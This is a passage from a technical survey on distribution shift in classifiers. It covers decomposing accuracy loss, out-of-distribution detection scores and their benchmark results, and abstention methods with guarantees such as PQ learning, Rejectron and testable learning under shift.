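- E_q[r_q] − E_s[r_q], the increase because deployment has inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Cai and colleagues cannot sample from s directly, so they train a domain classifier and use its probabilities as weights. When the two samples are equally large, each training example is weighted by its probability of coming from deployment, and each deployment example by its probability of coming from training. A night photograph that could not have come from the training set gets weight zero. Because the weights are probabilities, they cannot become infinite as importance weights can.

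In the example with 97% and 55% accuracy, suppose the missing region is night photographs. Then s contains only day photographs, the first two parts are zero, and the third is the whole increase of 8.4 points. Now suppose instead that 2% of the training photographs were taken at night, with the same error rates of 3% by day and 45% by night. The total increase is 7.6 points, and the third part is 6.7 of them. A large third part is therefore not enough to tell whether a group is absent from the training data or just very rare.

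The table gives their results in percentage points.

| Change from training to deployment | Harder shared inputs | Changed labels | Rare or absent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Employment, only ages up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, mostly ages up to 25 to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
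| Satellite images, aligned features | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The method correctly attributed both age shifts mainly to unfamiliar inputs. In the first row, Cai and colleagues had removed education from the records. People in Maryland are more educated on average, so people with the same remaining characteristics had different chances of having a job there. Restoring education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

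The satellite rows show how much the division depends on the features. Both networks classified land use from images, and here the method compared the networks' internal features instead of the raw images. Researchers had trained the second network so that its features looked alike in training and deployment. Making unfamiliar images look familiar in this way did little to help the network label them correctly. The part of the error increase due to unfamiliar inputs fell from 4.62 to 1.49 points, but the part due to changed labels rose by more than five, and the total increase fell only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

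Cai and colleagues note that the decomposition is invalid if the two supports do not overlap at all. Their theory of confidence intervals makes a stronger assumption, that the domain classifier's ideal probability stays away from 0 and 1. That assumption fails when the training data contains no older people. The estimate of 17.21 points is still plausible because those people receive zero weight in s, but the theory does not cover the estimate's stated standard error of about 0.3 points.

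Liu and colleagues applied the decomposition to census and traffic data, comparing pairs of states, cities or years. In 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, changed labels accounted for more than half the fall. Liu and colleagues suspect that the records omit local economic and political conditions that affect the outcome. They expect changed labels to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. Unfamiliar inputs probably had little chance of causing most of the fall in the census and traffic data, because most combinations of age, education and occupation occur in every US state.

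## Detecting single inputs outside the training support

A radiologist deciding whether to trust a classifier on a single X-ray cannot rely on tests that need a batch of inputs. Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how closely it resembles the training data and flags inputs that score too low. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace interest in such inputs back to 1969. They find that several fields, including anomaly detection and open-set recognition, have worked on nearly the same task with little contact between them.

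### Two errors, one of them invisible in training

Deciding which inputs to accept amounts to estimating a set from samples. The ideal set is the training support, A\*, but a detector will accept some other set, Â. The deficit is the part of the support that the detector rejects, and the excess is the part of Â that lies outside the support. *Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in an appendix on fine-tuning language models without damaging their earlier skills. Its method is meant to switch on newly learned weights only for inputs like the new training data, so any excess changes the model's behaviour where it should stay the same.

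They assume that the input space is bounded and that the training density is at least some constant c everywhere on the support. If the deployment density never exceeds M, the highest probability that deployment can place in the excess is

min{1, M × vol(Â \ A\*)}

Held-out training inputs can be used to estimate how often a detector rejects familiar inputs, but not how much it accepts outside the training support, because none of them lie there. A training objective that averages a loss over the training distribution has the same limitation, since inputs with zero training probability add nothing to the average. A detector that accepts exactly the support therefore gets the same value as one that also accepts a large region outside it, however many examples there are. Which detector results from training depends on the optimiser, the regularisation and the sets the detector can represent.

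Outlier examples constrain the detector only where they lie. In an example from Ben-Kish and colleagues, inputs can be anywhere from −10 to 10, training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the available outliers are uniform on [2, 3]. The rule "accept anything below 1.5" separates the two groups perfectly, but it also accepts all of [−10, 0]. Its excess has total length 10.5, so with M = 0.1 every deployment input could fall there.

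Spreading the outliers evenly over the whole interval would solve this. Their density would be 0.05 everywhere, and the training density exceeds that only on [0, 1], so the best classifier would accept exactly the support. But the number of outliers needed grows quickly with the dimension. If the support is a cube of side 1 inside a five-dimensional cube of side 20, only one uniform point in 3.2 million lands in the support, and very few land close enough to help locate its boundary.

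### Balls, neighbours and boundaries

The simplest detector puts a ball of radius r around each training input and accepts x if

min_i ‖x − x_i‖ ≤ r

Every training input lies in the support, so for any distribution the excess extends at most r beyond it. For inputs uniform on [0, 1] and r = 0.05, the excess has a total length of at most 0.1, with up to 0.05 at each end.

The drawback is that the detector rejects some inputs inside the support (the deficit). With 10 training inputs, an input well inside the interval has a 35% chance of rejection, since each training input has a 90% chance of being too far away to cover it and 0.9 to the power 10 is about 0.35. With 100 training inputs, the chance is below 0.003%. But in ten dimensions, a cube of width 0.1 covers only a ten-billionth of the unit cube, so even a million examples would leave almost all of the support uncovered. A larger radius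 reduces the deficit but allows more excess (accepted inputs outside the support). Ben-Kish and colleagues also note that the detector's memory use grows with the number of examples.

A nearest-neighbour detector usually measures the distance from a new input to its k-th closest training input rather than to the closest, which makes it less sensitive to a single stray training example. The operator sets the threshold so that, say, 95% of held-out training inputs fall below it. The method depends on a sensible measure of distance. Pixel distance is a poor measure for images, so practitioners often compare features from a trained network instead, and the result then depends on what that network has learned.

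One-class support vector machines store only some of the examples. The detector accepts x if

Σ_i α_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) ≥ ρ

The weights α_i are non-negative and add up to 1, and many are usually zero. Training sets them to minimise Σ_ij α_i α_j exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²), with no weight above 1/(νn) for n examples. The threshold ρ is the score of the examples exactly on the boundary. ν limits the share of training examples outside the boundary, so with 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 are outside. Fang and colleagues used a detector of this kind to separate inputs inside the training support from those outside it.

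The width setting γ largely determines the excess, and there is no way to tell from the training data which value is right. If γ is too small, the boundary may enclose the gap between two clusters. If it is too large, the accepted set shrinks to separate regions around individual examples. If a plain inner product replaces the exponential, the accepted set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the excess has no limit.

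Deep SVDD, a neural version of support vector data description, learns features that place the training inputs close to a central point, and it rejects inputs whose features are far from that point. Salehi and colleagues report that after many rounds of training it maps every input to the centre, including inputs unlike the training data. Its objective favours moving training inputs towards the centre but doesn't penalise moving other inputs there too.

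### Density models

A density detector fits a model p̂ to the training inputs and accepts x if p̂(x) ≥ τ. When the true density is at least c on the support, any τ between 0 and c would recover the support from a perfect model. Ben-Kish and colleagues bound what happens with an imperfect one. In the excess, p̂ is at least τ and the true density is zero, so each unit of volume there adds at least τ to the model's total error. Therefore

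vol(excess) ≤ (1/τ) ∫ |p̂(x) − p(x)| dx

If the total error is 0.02 and τ = 0.1, the excess has volume at most 0.2. But nobody can measure the total error on real data. Maximum likelihood training evaluates p̂ only at the training inputs, and a model can have the wrong density elsewhere for two reasons.

First, the model may be too simple. Suppose half the training inputs are uniform on [−3, −2] and half on [2, 3]. The best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 19/3, so its density is highest in the middle of the gap. Any threshold that accepts both groups accepts the gap as well, and more data will not change this.

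The second is that a model may put some of its probability outside the training support, and the training likelihood doesn't determine where. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and two models both spread 90% of their probability evenly over that interval. One spreads the remaining 10% evenly between 2 and 6, with density 0.025, and the other spreads it evenly between 7 and 8, with density 0.1. The two models have the same likelihood on every possible training sample, but with a density threshold of τ = 0.05, the first accepts only [0, 1] and the second also accepts [7, 8].

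For their language models, Ben-Kish and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussians to the network's internal activations. They fit a second mixture to a small sample of general text, and accept an input if its density is higher under the first mixture than under the second, rather than above a fixed threshold. The detector accepted about 16% of tokens from unrelated tasks. Smoothing its decisions over neighbouring tokens reduced this to 5%.

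Deep generative models of images can fail more severely. Salehi and colleagues note that autoregressive models, which predict an image one piece at a time, sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those in training. Part of the reason may be that the densest point of a high-dimensional distribution can be unlike any sample from it. Nearly all draws from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions lie about 10 units from the origin, but the density is about e⁵⁰ times higher at the origin than at a typical draw. A detector that thresholds this density would give an input of all zeros the best possible score.

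*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses two Gaussians to show that a more accurate density model is not necessarily a better detector. Familiar inputs have mean 0, unfamiliar inputs have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A model with mean 0 fits the familiar inputs perfectly, and it gives a random familiar input a higher density than a random unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises this figure to 92%, because smaller inputs then get higher densities. The ratio of the two groups' densities separates them best, but a model of the familiar inputs alone cannot provide it.

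Li and colleagues also found that detection can improve as the density fit gets worse. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of ImageNet photographs, then replaced the measured covariance, step by step, with a trivial one. Each step worsened the fit but improved detection. Among models trained on celebrity faces, those that assigned higher likelihood to new faces were not reliably better at detecting other photographs.

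The two Gaussians in the first example have the same support, so that example is not a support shift. Where the true training density is exactly zero, knowing that density would be enough to detect that an input is outside the support, whatever the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. But the density has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong in these regions because they contain no training inputs to correct it.

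### Scores taken from the classifier

Most recent detectors use an already trained classifier. In the table, f_k(x) is the logit for class k, p_k(x) is its softmax probability, and a is the vector of features from the last hidden layer. The mean feature vector of class k is μ_k, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Higher scores mean more familiar inputs.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
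| Confidence | max_k p_k(x) |
| Energy | log Σ_k exp f_k(x) |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min_k (a − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_k) |

The detector accepts x if x's score is at least τ. Researchers typically set τ so that 95% of familiar test inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, called the false positive rate. They also report the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for a detector no better than chance.

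The standard baseline flags an input as outside the training support when the network's confidence is low. It misses inputs outside the support on which the network is confident, and it wrongly flags inputs inside the support that fit two classes equally well.

Energy also depends on the size of the logits. Logits of 6 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 16 and 10, about 0.9975, but the energy scores are about 6 and 16. This helps if familiar inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones, and whether they do varies between networks. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) report an AUROC for energy of 84% with ResNet-50, 72% with a vision transformer and 59% with ConvNeXt-B, all trained on ImageNet. SCALE, which multiplies the features by a factor before computing the energy, reached 90% with ResNet-50 but only 65% with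 ConvNeXt-B. The formula for the factor relies on features never being negative, and in ConvNeXt they can be. Guglielmo and Masana instead sort each input's features by size and replace each one with the average training value at the same rank. Their method reached 87% with ResNet-50 and 85% with ConvNeXt-B.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, an offset of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first and 25 in the second. The score becomes unreliable if the features do not form roughly Gaussian clusters, or if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in ways the features don't record. A recent version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to length 1.

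Neither energy nor distance is reliably better. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares energy with Mahalanobis++, a distance score, on several sets of unfamiliar images. With ConvNeXt-B, the average AUROC was 57% for energy and 88% for Mahalanobis++. With MobileNetV3-L, it was 83% for energy and 72% for Mahalanobis++. An operator can find out which score suits a particular network only by testing both on unfamiliar inputs, and the inputs that turn up in deployment may differ from those tested.

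### Results on unseen classes

Standard benchmarks treat ImageNet photographs as familiar and photographs of other things as unfamiliar. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 scores on 15 sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives some of the false positive rates for EVA-02, their most accurate classifier.

| Unfamiliar images | Number of images | Wrongly accepted |
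|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| Hand-checked new classes (NINCO) | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| Other ImageNet classes (ImageNet-OOD) | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Surface textures | 5,640 | 21.2% |
| Similar classes (SSB-hard) | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

Each figure is for the score that did best on that set, so an operator who must choose a score in advance should expect worse results. Researchers often divide such sets into "near" and "far". *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that for ImageNet this division follows how hard the images are to detect, so the near sets should be harder.

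Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose 1% of 10,000 deployment images show new classes like those in NINCO. The detector would flag about 83 of these 100 images and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct.

Fi-ImageNet-1k contains photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept only the images their annotators could confidently give a different label.

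ImageNet's creators collected its training and validation images in much the same way, so these 655 photographs probably lie inside the training support. A perfect support detector would accept all of them. The 65% therefore reflects how hard it is to recognise new classes, which is a different problem from recognising inputs in the missing region. The easier sets test both problems at once, because their images came from other sources. Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that a detector may rely on such differences in collection.

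They also tested vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text. If a(x, t) is the match between image x and name t, one such detector uses the score

s(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / (Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_other a(x, t))

The second sum is over names of things outside the known classes. When these names came from a dictionary, eight models wrongly accepted 75% of Fi-ImageNet-1k on average. When a language model listed close relatives of each known class, they accepted 59%, and the best model accepted 51%. Supplying the true names of the unfamiliar objects reduced the average to 14%. The models could therefore tell most of these objects from the known classes, but only when given the right names.

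### Known classes under unseen conditions

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) divides inputs outside the support into those from known classes whose appearance has changed and those from classes absent from training. A classifier can't label a new class correctly, but it may well recognise a cat in a sketch or a degraded photograph. Some benchmarks therefore penalise detectors for rejecting such inputs. The "full-spectrum" evaluation in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), for example, counts corrupted images and artistic renditions of the known classes as in-distribution.

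In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) instead define an ideal detector as one that accepts every input the classifier labels correctly and rejects the rest, wherever they come from. They tested detection by this standard on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of corrupted images and images from unseen classes. AUROC here is the probability that a correctly classified input ranks above one the detector should reject. Confidence had an AUROC of 89.5% under the mildest corruption and 84.6% at the third of five strengths. On a similar mixture with 200 ImageNet classes, confidence had an AUROC of 92.6% and energy 89.3%.

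Zhu and Zhang point out that the best rule for catching misclassified inputs rejects those whose highest true class probability is low, while the best rule for catching new classes rejects inputs that are more likely under the distribution of unfamiliar inputs than under the familiar one. When they fine-tuned a network to give low-confidence predictions on outliers, it became worse at flagging its own mistakes on corrupted images. They got better results by training a small set of additional weights for each goal and averaging the two sets, which raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 93.7% under the mildest corruption.

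### CANARY

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, look for errors that confidence misses. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 computes 768 features for each image and reduces them to one confidence value. Small changes to an image's features affect this value along only one direction in feature space, not along the other 767. This is true of any smooth single-number score, so it does not prove that confidence misses anything useful. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it is only a necessary condition and use experiments to find out which of the unused information helps.

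They found that most distances between features repeat what confidence already contains. For instance, comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, raised the AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone. Once they combined the distance with confidence, the advantage was only about 0.2 points. The useful addition came from the variation that remains after removing the main directions in which the training features vary. CANARY measures this in four steps:

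1. Take the training images that the classifier labels correctly, and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. For a new image, subtract the average feature vector and remove those directions, which leaves a residual.
2. Measure the distance from this residual to the 100th nearest residual among training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance to a percentile, s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the confidence to a percentile, s_m, in the same way, so that high values are again typical of correct predictions.
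4. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, with w chosen on ordinary validation images.

If w = 0.9, an image with s_m = 0.9 and a very unusual residual, s_r = 0.01, scores about −0.56. An image with an ordinary residual, s_r = 0.9, would need an s_m of about 0.55 to score as low. So an unusual residual can lower an image's rank considerably, even though confidence has nine times the weight.

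Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet, each in 77 settings. The settings were 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a set of difficult natural photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions. All the images showed known classes, and the task was to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Their main measure averages the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible rate of abstention, then subtracts the value for a perfect ranking. On this measure, CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and setting. In the other three, it was worse by no more than the variation between random seeds. The table gives the mean AUROC for three of the networks.

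| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Energy | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

CANARY's improvements are consistent but small, at less than one point for each of these networks. The 385 settings are also less varied than they may seem, since 375 are artificial corruptions, and many corrupted images may not be outside the support. Gains were largest on the natural photographs and renditions, and for networks whose confidence already ranked predictions poorly.

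Shin and Kim state that CANARY cannot detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class. A handwritten letter O that a digit classifier classifies as a 0 is probably an example.

### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of these scores will make them reliable. A classifier is trained to separate its own classes, so it may not learn the features that distinguish those classes from everything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%. In their view, distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence measures whether the choice between known labels is uncertain, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

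Li and colleagues show that confidence can misclassify both familiar and unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which lowers the network's confidence even though the photographs are familiar. Confidence separated these photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures produced the same range of confidence as familiar images. Across 14 networks, confidence, energy and similar scores wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

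One study estimated how much a better distance could help by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images and treating its remaining errors as unavoidable. Some errors remained even for the largest network tested. A non-linear classifier might separate the features better, so "unavoidable" is probably too strong. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Results for vision-language models are similar, in that their features contained most of the necessary information but using it required knowing what the unfamiliar objects were.

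An extra class for unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Li and colleagues' case is less convincing against ensembles and Bayesian networks, which estimate how much uncertainty the training data leave about the model itself. They argue that this uncertainty disappears as familiar examples accumulate, and in their demonstration detection got worse with more data. However, they trained only a linear layer on fixed features, and enough data will determine such a layer's output for every input. As the two-worlds argument shows, a flexible class of rules can still contain rules that fit all the training data but disagree in the missing region, so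 uncertainty there can in principle remain. An ensemble won't detect it if all its members extrapolate in the same way.

The objection is also weaker if the aim is to catch wrong predictions. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on MultiNLI, a data set where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The confidence score accepted over 95% of examples from a different data set, SNLI, which they count as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting an example is a mistake only if the model labels it wrongly. By this standard, confidence is often the best simple score available, as Shin and Kim's results suggest, while the Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16 did worse than chance.

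Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the classifier should flag changed inputs or classify them correctly. Training a CIFAR-10 network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers improved its detection of most unseen classes, but reduced its accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than ten percentage points.

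## Abstaining with guarantees under an arbitrary shift

The detectors described so far come with no guarantee about how many wrong labels they let through, because that number depends on inputs nobody has sampled. Learning theorists have shown that a guarantee is possible under any shift if the classifier is allowed to abstain, the learner has a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, and the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules.

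A selective classifier consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. It returns h(x) if x is in S and abstains otherwise, so it errs only when it accepts an input and labels it wrongly. A confidence threshold is one way to choose S. The idea of letting a classifier abstain dates back at least to Chi-Keung Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, but most later theory assumed that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution.

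### Few errors in deployment, few rejections in training

A selective classifier can avoid all errors by rejecting everything, so a useful definition must also limit rejections. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, define PQ learning, named after the letters they use for the training and deployment distributions. For any p and q, and any true rule f in the class, a PQ learner must with high probability satisfy both

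P_{x∼q}[h(x) ≠ f(x) and x ∈ S] ≤ ε

P_{x∼p}[x ∉ S] ≤ ε

Errors are counted under the deployment distribution and rejections under the training distribution, because no learner can guarantee few rejections in deployment. Every deployment input could lie in a region where the training data do not determine the labels. This choice also avoids the two-worlds argument. Rejecting the whole missing region causes no errors and adds nothing to the rejection rate in training, because no training inputs fall there.

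The second condition still indirectly limits the rejection rate in deployment. That rate can exceed ε by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under p and q. If all the training photographs of cats and dogs were taken by day and half the deployment photographs were taken at night, this distance is 0.5. With ε = 1%, the learner may reject up to 51% of deployment photographs, including every one taken at night.

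Goldwasser and colleagues prove an often tighter bound for inputs with importance weights of at most Λ. The learner rejects at most a share Λε of such deployment inputs. If 10% of the training photographs are from night, no weight exceeds 5, so the learner can reject at most 5% of deployment photographs. It must then label at least nine in ten night photographs, and nearly all of its labels must be right.

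The error condition counts mistakes as a share of all deployment inputs, including rejected ones. If a learner rejects 90% of deployment inputs and misclassifies another 2%, it is wrong on 20% of the inputs it accepts.

Rejections can also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of software that infers gender from photographs of faces and was probably trained mainly on light-skinned people. A PQ learner might abstain on most dark-skinned faces, which could be harmful in itself. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied training data or not using machine learning.

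### Why unlabelled deployment inputs are necessary

A classifier that is right on 99% of training inputs can be wrong on every deployment input if they all fall in the remaining 1%. For example, a spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times. A sample of unlabelled deployment inputs can show where deployment inputs will concentrate, which training data alone cannot show.

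For example, suppose the true rule gives label 1 to a single unknown interval on a line and 0 to everything else, and all 10,000 training examples have label 0. The interval must then lie within one gap between neighbouring training inputs, but it could be any gap, and abstaining in all of them would mean abstaining on almost every input. The learner can instead predict 0 everywhere except in gaps that contain more than 20 of its 1,000 deployment inputs, where it abstains. It then makes at most 20 errors on those 1,000 inputs, or 2%. At most 47 gaps can contain that many inputs, and together they hold about 0.5% of the training distribution if each holds an average share.

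### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, works for any class of rules that assign one of two labels. It takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs.

1. Choose a rule h in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. At first, accept every input.
2. Find the rule c in the class with the highest score. The score is the share of deployment inputs that are still accepted and on which c disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of training examples on which they disagree.
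3. If the score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Ginsberg and colleagues based the Detectron on this search, but used the disagreements to raise an alarm about a whole batch.

Suppose each rule in the class labels points on a line 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. Training inputs are uniform over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, deployment inputs are uniform from 0 to 10, and the true threshold is 4.2. The missing region, from 4 to 6, has deployment probability 0.2, and any threshold in it fits the training labels. If step 1 picks 5, then h is wrong between 4.2 and 5, which is 8% of deployment inputs.

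Let n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. A threshold at 4 agrees with h on every training example and disagrees on about 100 deployment inputs, which gives a score of 0.1. Lowering it to 3.9 would add about 10 disagreements in deployment but also contradict about 12 training examples. Each contradicted training example subtracts 1.001 from the score, more than all the deployment inputs could add. Rejectron therefore chooses a threshold close to 4 and rejects the inputs between 4 and 5. In the next round it chooses one close to 6 and rejects those between 5 and 6. No rule that fits the training data now disagrees with h on more than a few accepted inputs, so the algorithm stops. It abstains on the missing region and makes no errors elsewhere.

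Rejectron rejects inputs whose labels the training data and the class of rules together do not determine, so it can accept inputs from the missing region. If the deployment inputs in this example lay between 10 and 12 instead, every threshold that fits the training data would give them label 1, and Rejectron would accept them all.

The error guarantee holds because the true rule f is one of the candidates in step 2. Both f and h fit every training example, so the score of f is the share of deployment inputs that h accepts and gets wrong. If that share were above ε, the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also rarely rejects new inputs from the training distribution. Every chosen c agrees with h on all the training examples, so none of them is rejected. Each round removes more than a share ε of the deployment inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The rejected region is therefore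 fairly simple, and a simple region that contains none of the n training examples probably has a low probability under the training distribution.

The exact bound depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds d = 1, because no threshold gives label 1 to the lower of two inputs and 0 to the higher. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in deployment is at most 2ε\* and the rejection rate in training at most ε\*, where

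ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For thresholds with δ = 0.05, this gives ε\* of about 9% for 10,000 examples and 1.1% for a million. A class with a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a neural network, needs about 160 million labelled examples before ε\* falls below 100%.

In ordinary learning with noiseless labels, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n), so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data. But they also obtain similar bounds on a given test set even when an adversary chooses the test inputs after seeing h and the training data.

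*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The learner sees an expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only the expert's states in the new one. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, and stops as soon as any policy in a small set of others that also fit them would act differently. If all the policies are deterministic, the size of this set does not depend on the length of the task.

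### When the labelling rule changes or lies outside the class

PQ learning assumes that one rule from the known class labels both training and deployment inputs. If the true rule in the threshold example returned to label 0 above 11 and deployment inputs lay between 10 and 12, Rejectron would accept all of them and mislabel half. Concept shift inside the training support is just as hard to notice. When a new law changes which images are illegal, some familiar images get new labels, but every rule that fits the old labels still agrees with h on them. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly exclude such changes.

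The guarantees allow some label noise. Rejectron still works, given enough extra examples, when each training label may be wrong with a probability that varies between inputs but stays below some limit under 1/2. If the only assumption is that some rule in the class has an error of at most η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the deployment error and the training rejection rate are both below √(η/8). With η = 2%, at least one of them may have to be 5% or more.

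### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that uses no labels, on images of eight lowercase letters. URejectron looks for pairs of rules in the class that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many deployment inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they disagree. This makes it easy to combine with any classifier, including one with more than two classes, but it may reject inputs unnecessarily. For the experiment, the researchers replaced the search for pairs with a single domain classifier and rejected the inputs that it most confidently assigned to deployment.

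Half of each test set was ordinary lowercase letters. In one test set, the other half was capital versions of the same letters. In the other, it was thousands of near-copies of eight images the classifier had got wrong, each copy with one pixel slightly altered. With a suitable threshold, the method had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters in both tests.

They compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from training data alone. On the test set with capitals, SelectiveNet rejected 46% of the images and had an error rate of only 0.8%. Since it rejected 21% of ordinary letters, it must have rejected about 71% of the capitals. On the test set with near-copies, its reported error rate was 77%. This figure probably refers to the near-copies alone, because half the test set was letters on which it made almost no mistakes. The unlabelled deployment inputs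 were needed against the adversary, but SelectiveNet handled the capitals, the more natural support shift, without them.

### The cost of finding a rule that disagrees

Step 2 of Rejectron is an ordinary fitting problem on an artificial data set. The data set contains n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled by h, and one copy of each accepted deployment input, with the opposite of h's label. Usually no rule fits all these labels, so the algorithm needs an optimiser that finds the rule with the fewest mistakes. For thresholds, the optimiser can simply try every position. But the problem is NP-hard even for some simple classes, including halfspaces, the rules that give label 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other.

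*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a weaker optimiser is enough. It needs to solve only reliable learning, which means finding a rule that has almost no false positives and misses few more positives than the best rule with no false positives. The paper's Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains a classifier and splits the inputs by predicted label. Within each part, it repeatedly trains a rule to flag deployment inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects whatever the rule flags.

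The split is necessary because the class may contain no rule that directly separates deployment inputs from training inputs. Suppose the class consists of halfspaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and deployment adds (0, 1) and (0, −1). The training labels do not determine the labels of the two new points, so the learner should reject both. However, any boundary through the origin that does not touch the new points puts them on opposite sides, so no halfspace in the class can flag both. After the algorithm splits the inputs by predicted label, each part contains one training point and one new point, which a halfspace can separate.

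Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner yields an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning is therefore probably intractable for some classes that are easy to learn without a shift, such as conjunctions (rules like "fever and cough and no rash"). An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient algorithm for learning DNFs, which join several conjunctions with "or". Theorists have sought such an algorithm for decades without success.

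### Accepting or rejecting the whole test set

Efficient algorithms become possible with stronger assumptions about the training inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, also let the learner give a coarser answer. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), the learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It then either rejects the entire deployment distribution or accepts and returns a classifier for all of it. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

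- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

A learner can decide whether to accept or reject by checking how many deployment inputs have labels that the training data leave uncertain. Suppose the true rule is a halfspace in the plane with its boundary through the origin, and the training data determine the boundary's angle to within one degree. Then only inputs within one degree of the estimated boundary have uncertain labels, and about 1.1% of inputs fall there under a standard Gaussian. If 0.9% of the deployment inputs fall there, the learner can accept with an error of at most about 0.9%. If 30% do, it should reject.

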